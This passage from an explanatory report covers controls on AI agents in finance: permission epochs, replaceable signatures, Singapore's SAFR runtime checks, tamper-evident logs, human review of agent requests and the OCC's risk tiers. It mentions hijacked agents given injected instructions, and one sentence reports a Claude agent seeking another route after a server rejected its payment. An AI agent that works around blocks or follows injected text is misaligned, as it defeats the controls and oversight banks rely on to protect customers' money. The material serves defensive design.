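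The organisation first sets a ceiling, which the agent's permissions can never exceed. A piece of evidence *e*, such as a test result, counts at time *t* only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. A test report could be valid, in the sense that it is recent and genuine, but not applicable, because the market has moved outside the conditions of the test. The organisation's policy then determines which permissions the remaining evidence supports. Each time these permissions change, a version number called the epoch goes up by one.

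Suppose a firm lets its agent place orders of up to $50,000, based on tests in calm markets. At 10:00 the agent gets approval for a $40,000 order under epoch 41, and the order joins a queue. At 10:01 prices begin to swing more widely than they did in any test. The evidence no longer applies, so the system lowers the limit to $5,000, requires human approval for each order and moves to epoch 42. When the queued order reaches the gateway in front of the broker, the gateway rejects it because it was approved under epoch 41. The agent can ask again under the new limits. If the market calms down, the old limit can return.

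Checking only the policy would miss this change, because nobody edited the policy. Short expiry times help, but a token with ten minutes left would still work during the crash. The same mechanism applies when a developer installs a new model. The new model doesn't automatically get the old one's permissions, because those were based on tests of the old model.

Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, and the gateway rejected the outdated orders. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't show whether it would prevent losses in a real market. The gateway reacts only to dependencies that someone has declared. If nobody declared that the agent's tests depended on a reliable price feed, the agent keeps its full permissions when the feed fails.

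### When a signature scheme has to be replaced

Signed tokens are useful only if attackers cannot forge the signatures. AgentCap signs its tokens with Ed25519, and Subramanian and Sengupta sign theirs with ECDSA. Both schemes rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. An attacker who could forge the policy engine's signature could create a token with any action, budget and expiry time. Most of the gateway's checks would then pass, because they compare the request with the forged token.

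On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The statement names no algorithm, and the companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). There is therefore no public evidence that the findings affect Ed25519 or ECDSA, but the statement does not rule it out.

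The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. Three days earlier, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, had backed a faster move to the standards in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

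Switching signature schemes once may not be enough, because newer schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, recovering secret keys and signing messages of the attacker's choice. No production system was at risk, but a gateway built around HAWK alone would have needed a new design.

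Token systems therefore need signature schemes that operators can replace. Each token can name the scheme used to sign it, but the gateway must accept only schemes on its own list, or an attacker could choose a broken one. To replace a scheme, the operator adds the new one to the list, has the policy engine start signing with it, and removes the old one once the last tokens signed with it have expired. AgentCap's payment tokens last 30 seconds, so the period when the gateway accepts both schemes could be under a minute.

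Signed records that must last for years, such as AP2 mandates kept for disputes, are harder to protect. Once a signature scheme is broken, anyone can forge a mandate and backdate it. Companies would need to add a timestamp signed under a newer scheme while the old signatures are still reliable.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's standards, is 2,420. A chain of three delegations needs four signatures, so its total would grow from 256 bytes to almost 10,000. Most web services could handle this, but it might strain small devices.

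A gateway can also check each token against the policy engine's record of issued tokens. A forged token would not be in the record, even if its signature were valid. Like an online check for cancelled tokens, this lookup slows every call, but for large payments the extra protection is probably worth the delay.

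## Singapore's proposal for a check before every agent action in finance

AgentCap and CaMeL come from research groups. In July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator and a group of firms proposed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a similar check for banks, insurers and payment companies. Before an agent pays a bill, places an order or settles a claim, software outside the agent compares the action with the institution's rules, decides what happens to it and records the decision.

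The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published SAFR on 3 July with financial institutions and fintech firms. MAS describes it as an industry white paper in its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026). SAFR came out of BuildFin.ai, a programme in which financial firms, technology suppliers and research institutes develop AI tools together.

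Although a regulator helped to publish SAFR, it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), and it does not indicate what future guidance will require. Banks can therefore ignore it without defying the regulator, and adopting it does not guarantee that the regulator will be satisfied.

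### The record and the four components

Under SAFR, an agent must declare an action before taking it. The declaration goes into a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that work with this record.

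Suppose a small importing firm's agent proposes to pay a supplier S$8,000. The agent identity component must match the request to an entry in a register of known agents before any other check starts. The controls repository, which is the institution's rulebook, then supplies the rules that apply to this payment. These may come from company policy, regulation, the terms of the product or the customer's mandate. The disposition engine compares the payment with those rules and chooses an outcome. The audit log then stores the proposed action, the rules applied and the result.

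The envelope for this payment might look like the following illustration. Its fields differ in how far the bank can rely on them.

| Field | Example | How the bank can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Treasury assistant 12 | Compare it with the register |
| Action | Pay S$8,000 to a packaging supplier | Compare it with the payment order |
| Authority | Mandate signed by the firm's owner | Verify the signature |
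| Evidence | Invoice 2207 | Ask the supplier, or search the firm's accounts |
| Reason | "The invoice falls due on Friday" | Check the date, but not whether this was the agent's real reason |

The agent's stated reason can help an investigator later, but it is a poor basis for approving the payment because a hijacked model can give a false one, as with AgentCap's declared purposes. The register has a similar limit, since a hijacked agent still has its proper identity. Protecting the customer therefore depends on rules that use facts the bank already holds, such as the payee, the amount and the signed mandate.

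Institutions can connect SAFR to an agent in two ways, according to the trade site Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent produces the record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway is harder to bypass, provided the agent has no other route to those systems, but it receives only the request and may have to leave the reason blank. Native integration captures more of the agent's reasoning but depends on the agent's software to submit every action. A bank could combine them by having the agent write the record and the gateway block any request without one.

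### Four outcomes for two customers

SAFR's disposition engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring (the "observe" option). AgentCap's policy engine can only issue a capability token or deny the request.

Observe gives little protection when an action is hard to undo, because it only flags the action for someone to review afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* describes how, in March, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. An outgoing payment can become unrecoverable in less time. Observe is better suited to mistakes that cost little or are easy to reverse, such as overpaying a regular supplier who will return the money.

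The following hypothetical example does not come from the SAFR paper. Mei is a pensioner whose agent pays household bills. Her mandate allows payments of up to S$200 to payees on her list, requires her approval for larger payments to them, and forbids payments to anyone else. Arjun owns the importing firm. His mandate allows payments of up to S$10,000 to listed payees and requires his approval for larger payments and for new payees. The bank also flags any payment more than three times the usual amount for that payee. Arjun usually pays his packaging supplier about S$2,500.

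| Proposed action | Mei's agent | Arjun's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a S$90 electricity bill to a listed payee | Auto-execute | Auto-execute |
| Transfer S$8,000 to a listed payee | Escalate | Observe |
| Pay S$300 to a new payee | Deny | Escalate |

The bank ranks the outcomes from least to most strict: auto-execute, observe, escalate, deny. For customer *u* and action *a*, the result is

D(*u*, *a*) = the stricter of B(*u*, *a*) and M(*u*, *a*),

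where B is the outcome under the bank's rules and M is the outcome under the customer's mandate. Arjun's mandate would execute the S$8,000 transfer automatically, but the bank's rule flags it because it exceeds S$7,500. Observe is stricter than auto-execute, so the payment goes ahead with a flag.

If the bank rated only the action, it would have to treat both S$8,000 transfers the same way. If it escalated both, Arjun would have to approve every large invoice. If it observed both, a hijacked agent could take S$8,000 of Mei's savings before anyone reviewed the payment. If the bank rated only the customer, either Mei would have to approve her electricity bill or Arjun's agent could pay a stranger without asking him.

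These mandates need two more rules to work. Mei's needs a limit on the monthly total, because 40 payments of S$200 also come to S$8,000. The bank must also require the customer's approval to add a payee to either list. Otherwise an agent could add a stranger to Arjun's list and then pay them up to S$10,000 automatically.

### How a log can convince an outsider

After a loss, the bank that kept the log may have a reason to change it. SAFR therefore calls for an append-only log, to which the bank can add entries but not edit old ones, and in which tampering leaves evidence. The usual way to build one is a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers both its own text and the hash before it:

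*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

Here are three entries for Mei's agent, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S$90 to the power company: auto-execute | 0000 | 9c41 |
| 2 | S$8,000 to a listed payee: escalate, customer refused | 9c41 | 2f7a |
| 3 | S$300 to a new payee: deny | 2f7a | e05d |

Suppose the bank sent the S$8,000 by mistake, and an employee later changes "refused" to "approved". The hash of entry 2 becomes 71b8, which no longer matches the previous hash stored in entry 3. The employee can hide the mismatch by recalculating entry 3, but the final hash then changes from e05d to b316. An auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash, so the bank has to send its latest hash to someone outside the bank, perhaps every hour.

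Hashing takes very little computation, but checking one old entry can be slow because the auditor must recompute the hash of every later entry up to the hash on file. Arranging the hashes in a tree reduces the work to about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. Privacy is a harder problem, because deleting a customer's details from an entry breaks the chain. The bank can avoid this by keeping the details elsewhere and putting only a salted hash of them in the log.

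A hash chain protects the bank's log entries whether or not they are true. It also cannot reveal an action that the bank never logged. To find an unlogged action, an auditor has to compare the log with a separate record, such as the list of payments that left the bank.

Even an accurate log doesn't show whether the bank ran the rule-checking program it says it ran. Hardware attestation can show this. Some processors have a protected area and a secret signing key that the manufacturer vouches for. When a program starts in that area, the chip computes a hash of the code and signs it together with a random number that the auditor has just sent. If the hash matches that of the version the auditor reviewed, the auditor knows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that code. The random number shows that the report is new.

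Attestation usually slows a program by a few per cent, and it requires suitable servers and a new review whenever the code changes. It does not show that the program received correct data, so a checker that reads the wrong limit for Mei will still pass attestation. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the server extracted signing keys from Intel processors in an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness if the auditor is concerned about the bank itself, which may own the server. Running the checker in an independent data centre would help.

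A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that hidden data satisfies a rule without revealing the data. Suppose Arjun's bank wants to prove to a foreign bank that a payment *x* was within Arjun's limit *L*, and to keep both figures private. It publishes two salted hashes,

*C*₁ = H(salt₁, *x*) and *C*₂ = H(salt₂, *L*),

and computes a proof π that it knows values that match both hashes and satisfy *x* ≤ *L*. The foreign bank runs Verify(*C*₁, *C*₂, π), which returns yes or no. It also needs Arjun's signature on *C*₂ and evidence that *C*₁ belongs to the real payment, because otherwise the first bank could prove a true statement about invented numbers.

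An ordinary program compares two numbers in billionths of a second, while creating a proof of the comparison can take milliseconds to seconds and requires specialist programming. The rule must also be exact, such as "the amount is at most the limit", rather than a judgment such as "this investment suits the customer". Proving that a whole language model ran correctly takes far more computation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to do this for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems are faster, but a bank has little reason to attempt this for SAFR. Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, a software vendor's page, describes the disposition engine as deterministic, so the bank would need to prove only that the rules gave the recorded outcome.

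A zero-knowledge proof adds little for a supervisor that can demand the bank's records. It is more useful between companies that have no right to see each other's data. For a bank starting now, a hash chain offers the most protection for the least money, provided the latest hash is regularly copied outside the bank.

### Trials without published figures

Financial firms have applied SAFR in three areas, according to the authority's announcement. In payments and treasury work, agents carried out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they reviewed documents and wrote structured assessments for compliance checks. In client service, they produced insights about clients and drafted material for staff, within approved limits on content. The examples came from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife, according to Fintech News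 Singapore.

The announcement says the agents made payments more efficient and compliance reviews faster and more consistent, but gives no figures for these gains. It also does not state how many actions the agents proposed, how many the checks stopped, or how often a check blocked a legitimate action. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) also relies on the authority's account of the uses. Without such figures, the trials show that firms could fit SAFR into several kinds of work, but not that it prevented losses.

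The trials also differ in how closely they match SAFR's purpose. The framework is for agents that act on their own, for instance by sending payments or approving credit, rather than only make recommendations. The payment trials fit that purpose, while those in the other two areas mostly involved assessments and drafts, which staff can correct before they affect a client.

Those drafts are also harder to check. A rule can confirm that a payment is below S$200, but not that a summary of a client's finances is accurate. A bank could scan drafts for forbidden phrases or missing warnings, but it would need a person or another model to judge the meaning, and a model can make mistakes or be manipulated by the same injected text.

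### How carefully people review agents' requests

Escalation protects customers only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. SAFR is based on the view that people cannot review everything, and in a passage that Akka quotes, the paper calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the speed and volume of agents' decisions. Suppose a bank's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and each review takes three minutes. Escalating 1% of them would take five hours of staff time, but escalating 10% would take 50 hours, more than six people can work in an eight-hour day.

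The best recent measurements come from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Its study from a month earlier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some experienced users had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole.

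An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that people are careless, since most requests may be harmless. Suppose a bank escalates 500 actions a day, five of them fraudulent. A reviewer who studies each request might reject 35, including all five frauds. A reviewer who rejects 35 at random would also approve 93%, but would catch only about one fraud every three days.

To tell them apart, the bank has to know how many bad requests each reviewer catches. It could add harmless test requests, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the invoice, to the queue and count how many each reviewer rejects. The coding figures can't replace this count because programmers approve commands in their own projects and can often undo mistakes, while a trained bank employee may take more care with someone else's money. Customers who approve payments on their phones are probably closer to the programmers,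 and in the example above Mei and Arjun do the reviewing.

The reviewer also sees only part of the agent's work. As Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues, a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. A S$300 payment to a new payee may look reasonable on its own but make no sense given what the agent did before it. The approval screen should therefore show the agent's earlier steps and the bank's own facts about the payee, such as the account's age, and clearly label the agent's explanation as coming from the agent.

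The bank also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Refusing the action after a delay is the safer choice for most payments, because the agent can ask again. But if a company's agent must post collateral by a deadline, a refusal could cost more than the mistake the review was meant to catch.

### Singapore's other frameworks and what comes next

SAFR is one of three documents from 2026 that a financial firm in Singapore might consult about agents. The first is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers every industry. Singapore launched it in Davos on 22 January, according to Withers' *Singapore’s framework for agentic AI systems* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four themes as risk limits, human accountability, technical controls and user responsibility. For example, organisations should tell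 users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, and train people so that they keep essential skills. A bank could use this framework to decide which jobs to give an agent, then use SAFR to check each action before the agent takes it.

The authority's Guidelines on AI Risk Management carry more weight because they set out what supervisors expect. Breaching them is not an offence, but the authority can take compliance into account when it assesses an institution. The authority consulted on them in November 2025, as recorded in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks, and the firm must manage them from development through use. Institutions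 also remain accountable for AI that other companies supply or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so a bank could not blame an agent's developer for a failed check.

| Document | Who issued it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Voluntary; open to public feedback when launched |
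| SAFR | MAS with financial and fintech firms | Industry paper; the authority has announced a new phase |
| Guidelines on AI Risk Management | MAS | Issued; Sections 3 and 4 apply from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 from 7 October 2028 |

The authority plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, according to Benicia Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Experience with SAFR could inform that guidance, although there is no commitment to this in the paper.

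Work on SAFR has moved from a bank's own agents to its customers' agents. Goh (2026) reported in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that the authority's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers on 19 November not to give agents their login details. Like the US banks that had blocked outside agents a month earlier, Chia said that a bank cannot tell whether an agent is doing only what the customer authorised.

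Singapore is responding by creating an official way for agents to access banks. The new phase of SAFR will develop a common "know your agent" protocol that lets a bank check an agent's identity, whom it represents, its authority and mandate, its origin and its reliability. The bank can then set terms for that agent and give it a dedicated, secure channel. Chia wants controls to become stronger as an agent's discretion and the impact of its actions increase, which is the same principle as rating the customer and the action together.

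The authority will also set up a sandbox, a controlled setting for trials, with the Future of Finance Institute, a new body that began work in November under an interim chief executive from the authority (Tan Nai Lun, 2026, *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). In one planned use, an agent will watch a company's cash and upcoming payments, decide when to move money, and move it as tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits recorded on a digital ledger. The company will set the agent's mandate, and the bank will set the terms on which it accepts each instruction. In the second planned use, customers' agents will pay with digital money after the bank or payment company has checked their identity and authority.

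The day before Chia's speech, Gan (2026) announced three national AI missions for Singapore's financial sector in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, one of which is safe transactions by agents. Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. The protocol could show which of these happened, but banks and customers will still need a rule on who pays.

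## The US bank regulator's risk tiers for AI agents

A check like SAFR determines what happens to each action an agent proposes. A bank also has to decide how strict the controls on a job should be before it gives that job to an agent. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing such decisions. Under the framework, which banks don't have to follow, a use of AI can be rated by the harm it could do and how freely the system acts, rather than by how advanced the technology is.

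### The gap in the April guidance

US regulators have long asked banks to manage model risk, the chance of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused calculation, such as a formula that estimates whether a borrower will repay. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011. The new version, published in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13), does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and planned to ask the public for information about how banks use them.

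This left a bank with guidance for the formula that scores a loan application but none for an agent that reads the application and writes to the applicant. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. That exclusion covers a simple program that pays invoices on their due date and most of the programs that check an agent's tool calls.

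The OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun to discuss AI in every routine examination without waiting for new guidance, according to Tolomia (2026), which cites a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. Examiners mostly wanted to find out what banks were doing and did not require particular practices. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC supervises fewer banks, but they include the four largest.

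### Why a simple agent can need stricter controls

The OCC announced the new framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54. The title follows an executive order that renamed AI, so "super intelligence" here includes ordinary chatbots as well as more powerful systems. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance omitted.

The main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggests that banks classify uses by these consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (how much of the decision the bank has handed to the software), and by the degree of human oversight. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

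The example is a useful correction for a bank that sends its newest technology to a review committee but lets an old payment script run unsupervised. A model's capability still matters, though. If a server rejects a payment, a simple script stops or tries again, while a capable agent may look for another route, as Claude did in some of the incidents Anthropic reported. Replacing a script with such an agent increases the bank's risk, even if the job and the payment limit stay the same.

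The OCC groups 16 components under six pillars. Purpose covers what the agent may do, and risk covers the consequences if it does the job badly. Control covers ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions, and oversight covers who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it. Resilience is the bank's ability to contain a failure and keep working, and assurance is the evidence that the controls still work.

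Examiners are supposed to consider how AI adds to a bank's existing risks, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk. A wire that an AI agent sends to the wrong account is still an operational failure, and an unlawful loan refusal is still a compliance failure. Banks need not set a separate limit on the total AI risk they will accept.

### Writing down what an agent may do

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what a bank may record before it deploys an agent and after any material change. The record can cover the agent's intended job, the jobs it should not do, who or what may call on it, its data and systems, the actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it.

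The table below shows how a bank might fill in this record for an agent that pays the bank's own suppliers by wire. The entries are invented, and the last column adds the control that would enforce each one.

| Item | Entry for the wire agent | Control that enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended job | Pay approved supplier invoices | The payment server requires an approved invoice number |
| Excluded job | Change a supplier's bank details | The agent's credential lacks this permission |
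| Who may call on it | The invoicing system and two named employees | The bank's login system |
| Data and systems | Invoices, the supplier list and one bank account | The scope of the access token |
| Possible actions | Wires of up to $50,000 each and $200,000 a day | The payment server, which keeps a running total |
| Review or suspension | Review any larger wire; suspend after two rejected orders | The payment server holds the order or blocks the agent |

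Without the last column, the record shows only what the bank intends the agent to do. An examiner could compare the record with the agent's credentials, as in the test Zhou and Zhang propose. If the bank records that the agent pays only suppliers but the agent's token allows payments to anyone, the recorded limit does not exist.

The reference to material changes is just as important. If the bank gives the wire agent a tool for reading email so that it can answer suppliers' questions, its job and payment limits stay the same, but strangers can now send it text. The bank should then classify the agent again.

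### Classifying three uses

Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, the impact on customers and finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance (where the model and its data come from), permission scope and interdependencies with other systems. The framework's third section adds definitions of the tiers and a method for sorting uses into them. Both are illustrative, so a bank can design its own.

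The table below applies some of these factors to three uses. Its low, medium and high ratings are examples, not the OCC's tier definitions.

| Factor | Drafting an internal memo | Answering balance queries | Sending wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a failure | An employee reads a wrong figure | A customer overdraws, or a stranger learns the balance | The bank pays a thief |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct before anyone uses the memo | The bank can correct a wrong balance but cannot recall disclosed data | Recovery usually depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank |
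| Autonomy | An employee decides what to do with the draft | The agent answers without review | The agent pays without review, up to its limit |
| Permission scope | Selected internal files | Read access to customers' accounts | Power to move money |
| Reasonable rating | Low | Medium | High |

The rating applies to each use of a model, so the same model could do all three jobs, and a small change to a job could alter its rating. If the memo recommends refusing a loan and the employee nearly always follows it, the agent has far more influence than its title suggests. If the balance agent can also change a customer's phone number, a thief could use it to redirect the account's security codes. The wire agent becomes less risky if it only prepares orders and an employee with a separate login sends them.

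The number of actions matters too. An agent that answers 50,000 balance queries a day with a 0.5% error rate gives customers 250 wrong answers. Each mistake may be small, but together they could justify stricter testing than the rating of any single answer would.

A bank also has to decide how to combine the factors. Averaging them, an obvious method, gives a poor result. If the bank scores each factor from 1 for low risk to 3 for high risk, the OCC's two examples might score as follows.

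| Factor | Simple agent that sends wires | Advanced model that drafts memos |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 3 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 1 |
| Customer and financial impact | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 3 |
| Explainability | 1 | 3 |
| Provenance | 1 | 3 |
| Permission scope | 2 | 2 |
| Interdependencies | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The averages are almost equal, although only the wire agent can send the bank's money out. Its simple code offsets this ability in the average. Using each system's highest score does not separate them either, because both have at least one 3.

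A better method would set the tier by consequence, reversibility and autonomy, and use the other factors to choose specific controls. The wire agent scores 3 on each of these three factors, and the memo model scores 1 on each. Because the memo model handles sensitive data, the bank would still have a reason to restrict which files it can open, but not to make a manager approve every draft. This method fits the OCC's suggestion that classification may depend on the consequences of failure and the transfer of agency.

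### Approval before an action and monitoring during it

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it or the software carries it out. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice between them can depend on factors such as the consequences, reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the volume of work.

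The practical ability to stop an agent in time is the harder condition to meet. The Federal Reserve's wire service settles each payment individually, and a settled payment is final. Suppose a hijacked agent sends a $50,000 wire every ten seconds, and an employee needs three minutes to notice the alert and stop the agent. By then the agent could have sent 18 wires totaling $900,000, even though the employee was monitoring it and had the authority to stop it.

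The $200,000 daily cap in the earlier example would stop the agent after four wires, before the employee had finished reading the alert. The bank could also hold each wire for 15 minutes to give the employee time to cancel it. Approval before every wire would be safer still, but only if reviewers stayed careful, so a bank could reasonably require it for large or unusual wires and rely on the cap and the delay for the rest.

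Monitoring suits the balance agent better. Employees could review a sample of its conversations each day and switch it off if errors increased. But they couldn't take back a balance it had already disclosed to a stranger, so the bank's server should confirm the customer's identity before the agent receives any account data.

A tier applies to a whole job, while SAFR's four outcomes apply to single actions. A bank could use the tier to decide which jobs need a check before every action, and the check could then treat a $500 wire differently from a $45,000 one.

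### What the framework requires of banks

The framework is a resource for examiners. It doesn't require a licence or prior approval for AI agents, so a bank doesn't have to submit its wire agent to the OCC before using it. The OCC also doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The agency took the same approach to cybersecurity in 2023, when it published a work programme for examiners that banks did not have to use, the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported.

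An OCC rule also limits how examiners can use guidance. According to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, examiners may not issue a bank a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that it has to address, for failing to follow guidance. They can mention guidance as an example of good practice, but their criticisms must concern specific practices or conditions that could threaten the bank's soundness, harm consumers or break the law.

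An examiner therefore could not criticise a bank merely because it has no tiers for its agents, but could object if an agent can wire any amount to any account and nobody can stop it in time. The bank's legal duties are the same whether an employee or an agent sends the money. For example, it must still screen wires against sanctions lists and tell its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident. The OCC's safety and soundness standards, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), are also binding, and the agency can act against a bank whose internal controls or information security do not meet them.

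In practice, the bank would need evidence to persuade the examiner that its wire agent is safe. Useful evidence would include:

- the permitted-use record, with the matching credentials and server limits
- the reasons for the agent's rating, and the date of the last review
- results of tests with forged invoices and injected instructions, run again after each change of model
- a log of payments, refusals and human decisions that the agent cannot edit
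- proof that staff can stop the agent and send urgent wires without it
- the name of the person responsible for the agent

The last item may be the hardest for a large bank. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article about the April guidance, asks whether banks could, without first making a phone call, name the person accountable for every agent in their critical processes, not just a committee or department. A bank that has let each department set up its own agents may not even have a complete list of them.

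The evidence may also have to cover outside agents that use a bank's channels. Morrison Foerster includes these agents among the subjects of resilience planning, so the banks that restricted such agents in October could be asked how they detect them and what they do when detection fails.

### Flexibility or a clear standard

The OCC has good reasons to avoid detailed rules for now. It expects the technology and its uses to keep changing and plans to update the framework regularly. In May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also called for adaptable guidance on AI, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Requiring human approval of every agent payment would have forced banks to staff thousands of reviews that a limit enforced on the server could handle better. A small bank with one chatbot would gain little from controls written for a bank with hundreds of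 agents.

Harker (2026) argued in September, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already had some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even without new rules. The wire agent example supports this view, since caps, separate logins and lists of approved payees were standard protections against dishonest employees long before banks had agents.

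A bank cannot tell from the framework how much control is enough. The OCC writes that controls "could increase" with the consequences, but it does not require specific controls at specific levels of risk. Two banks could give similar wire-transfer agents daily caps of $200,000 and $20 million, and both could argue that they had considered the right factors. Two examiners could also disagree about the same agent. This uncertainty may lead cautious banks to avoid useful agents and bolder banks to accept too much risk.

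Banks don't have to use the framework, but they know that examiners may ask questions based on it, so many will probably prepare as if it were a standard. Morrison Foerster notes that the document gives banks insight into what examiners may consider, but does not recommend treating it as a standard. The American Banker article makes the broader complaint that the April guidance left open who governs systems that act without being asked. The November framework partly answers that complaint by assigning the subject to existing areas such as compliance, cybersecurity and internal audit, but it lets each bank decide the level of control.

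The OCC could reduce the uncertainty by setting a few minimum requirements for actions that are hard to reverse and leaving low-risk uses to the banks. It could require, for example, a cap enforced outside the model and a tested way to stop the agent. These requirements would not depend on the type of model, so they would be less likely to become outdated.

### International and European approaches

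A bank's own tiers can miss risks that many banks share. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the international financial system for the G20 countries, focuses on these shared risks. In a 2024 report on AI, it warned about dependence on a small number of suppliers, similar behaviour across markets, cyberattacks, and weaknesses in models and data. Suppose 20 banks each give their balance agent a medium rating, and all 20 agents run on the same company's model. If the model fails, customers of all 20 banks call for help at once. Each rating may have been reasonable for the individual bank, but none reflects the combined effect. The OCC's interdependencies factor could prompt a bank to plan for this failure, but a single bank cannot see how many others depend on the same supplier.

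European supervisors have more binding rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks' technology, including AI agents. Banks must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The law does not set tiers for agents, but a bank that runs its wire agent on an outside company's model must meet these duties whatever rating it gives the agent.

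In Europe, a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it uses its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold. For the largest euro area banks, this supervisor is the European Central Bank. The requirement would cover an AI model that estimates loan losses for that calculation, but not an agent that sends wire transfers.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks with such permission to sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity. Its policy, in force since May 2024, also asks them to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. A simple script that can send wires may not be complex enough to qualify. The OCC's approach suits that case better, because the script's power to move money can put it in a high tier however simple its code is.

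## Limiting an agent's access to health records with SMART on FHIR

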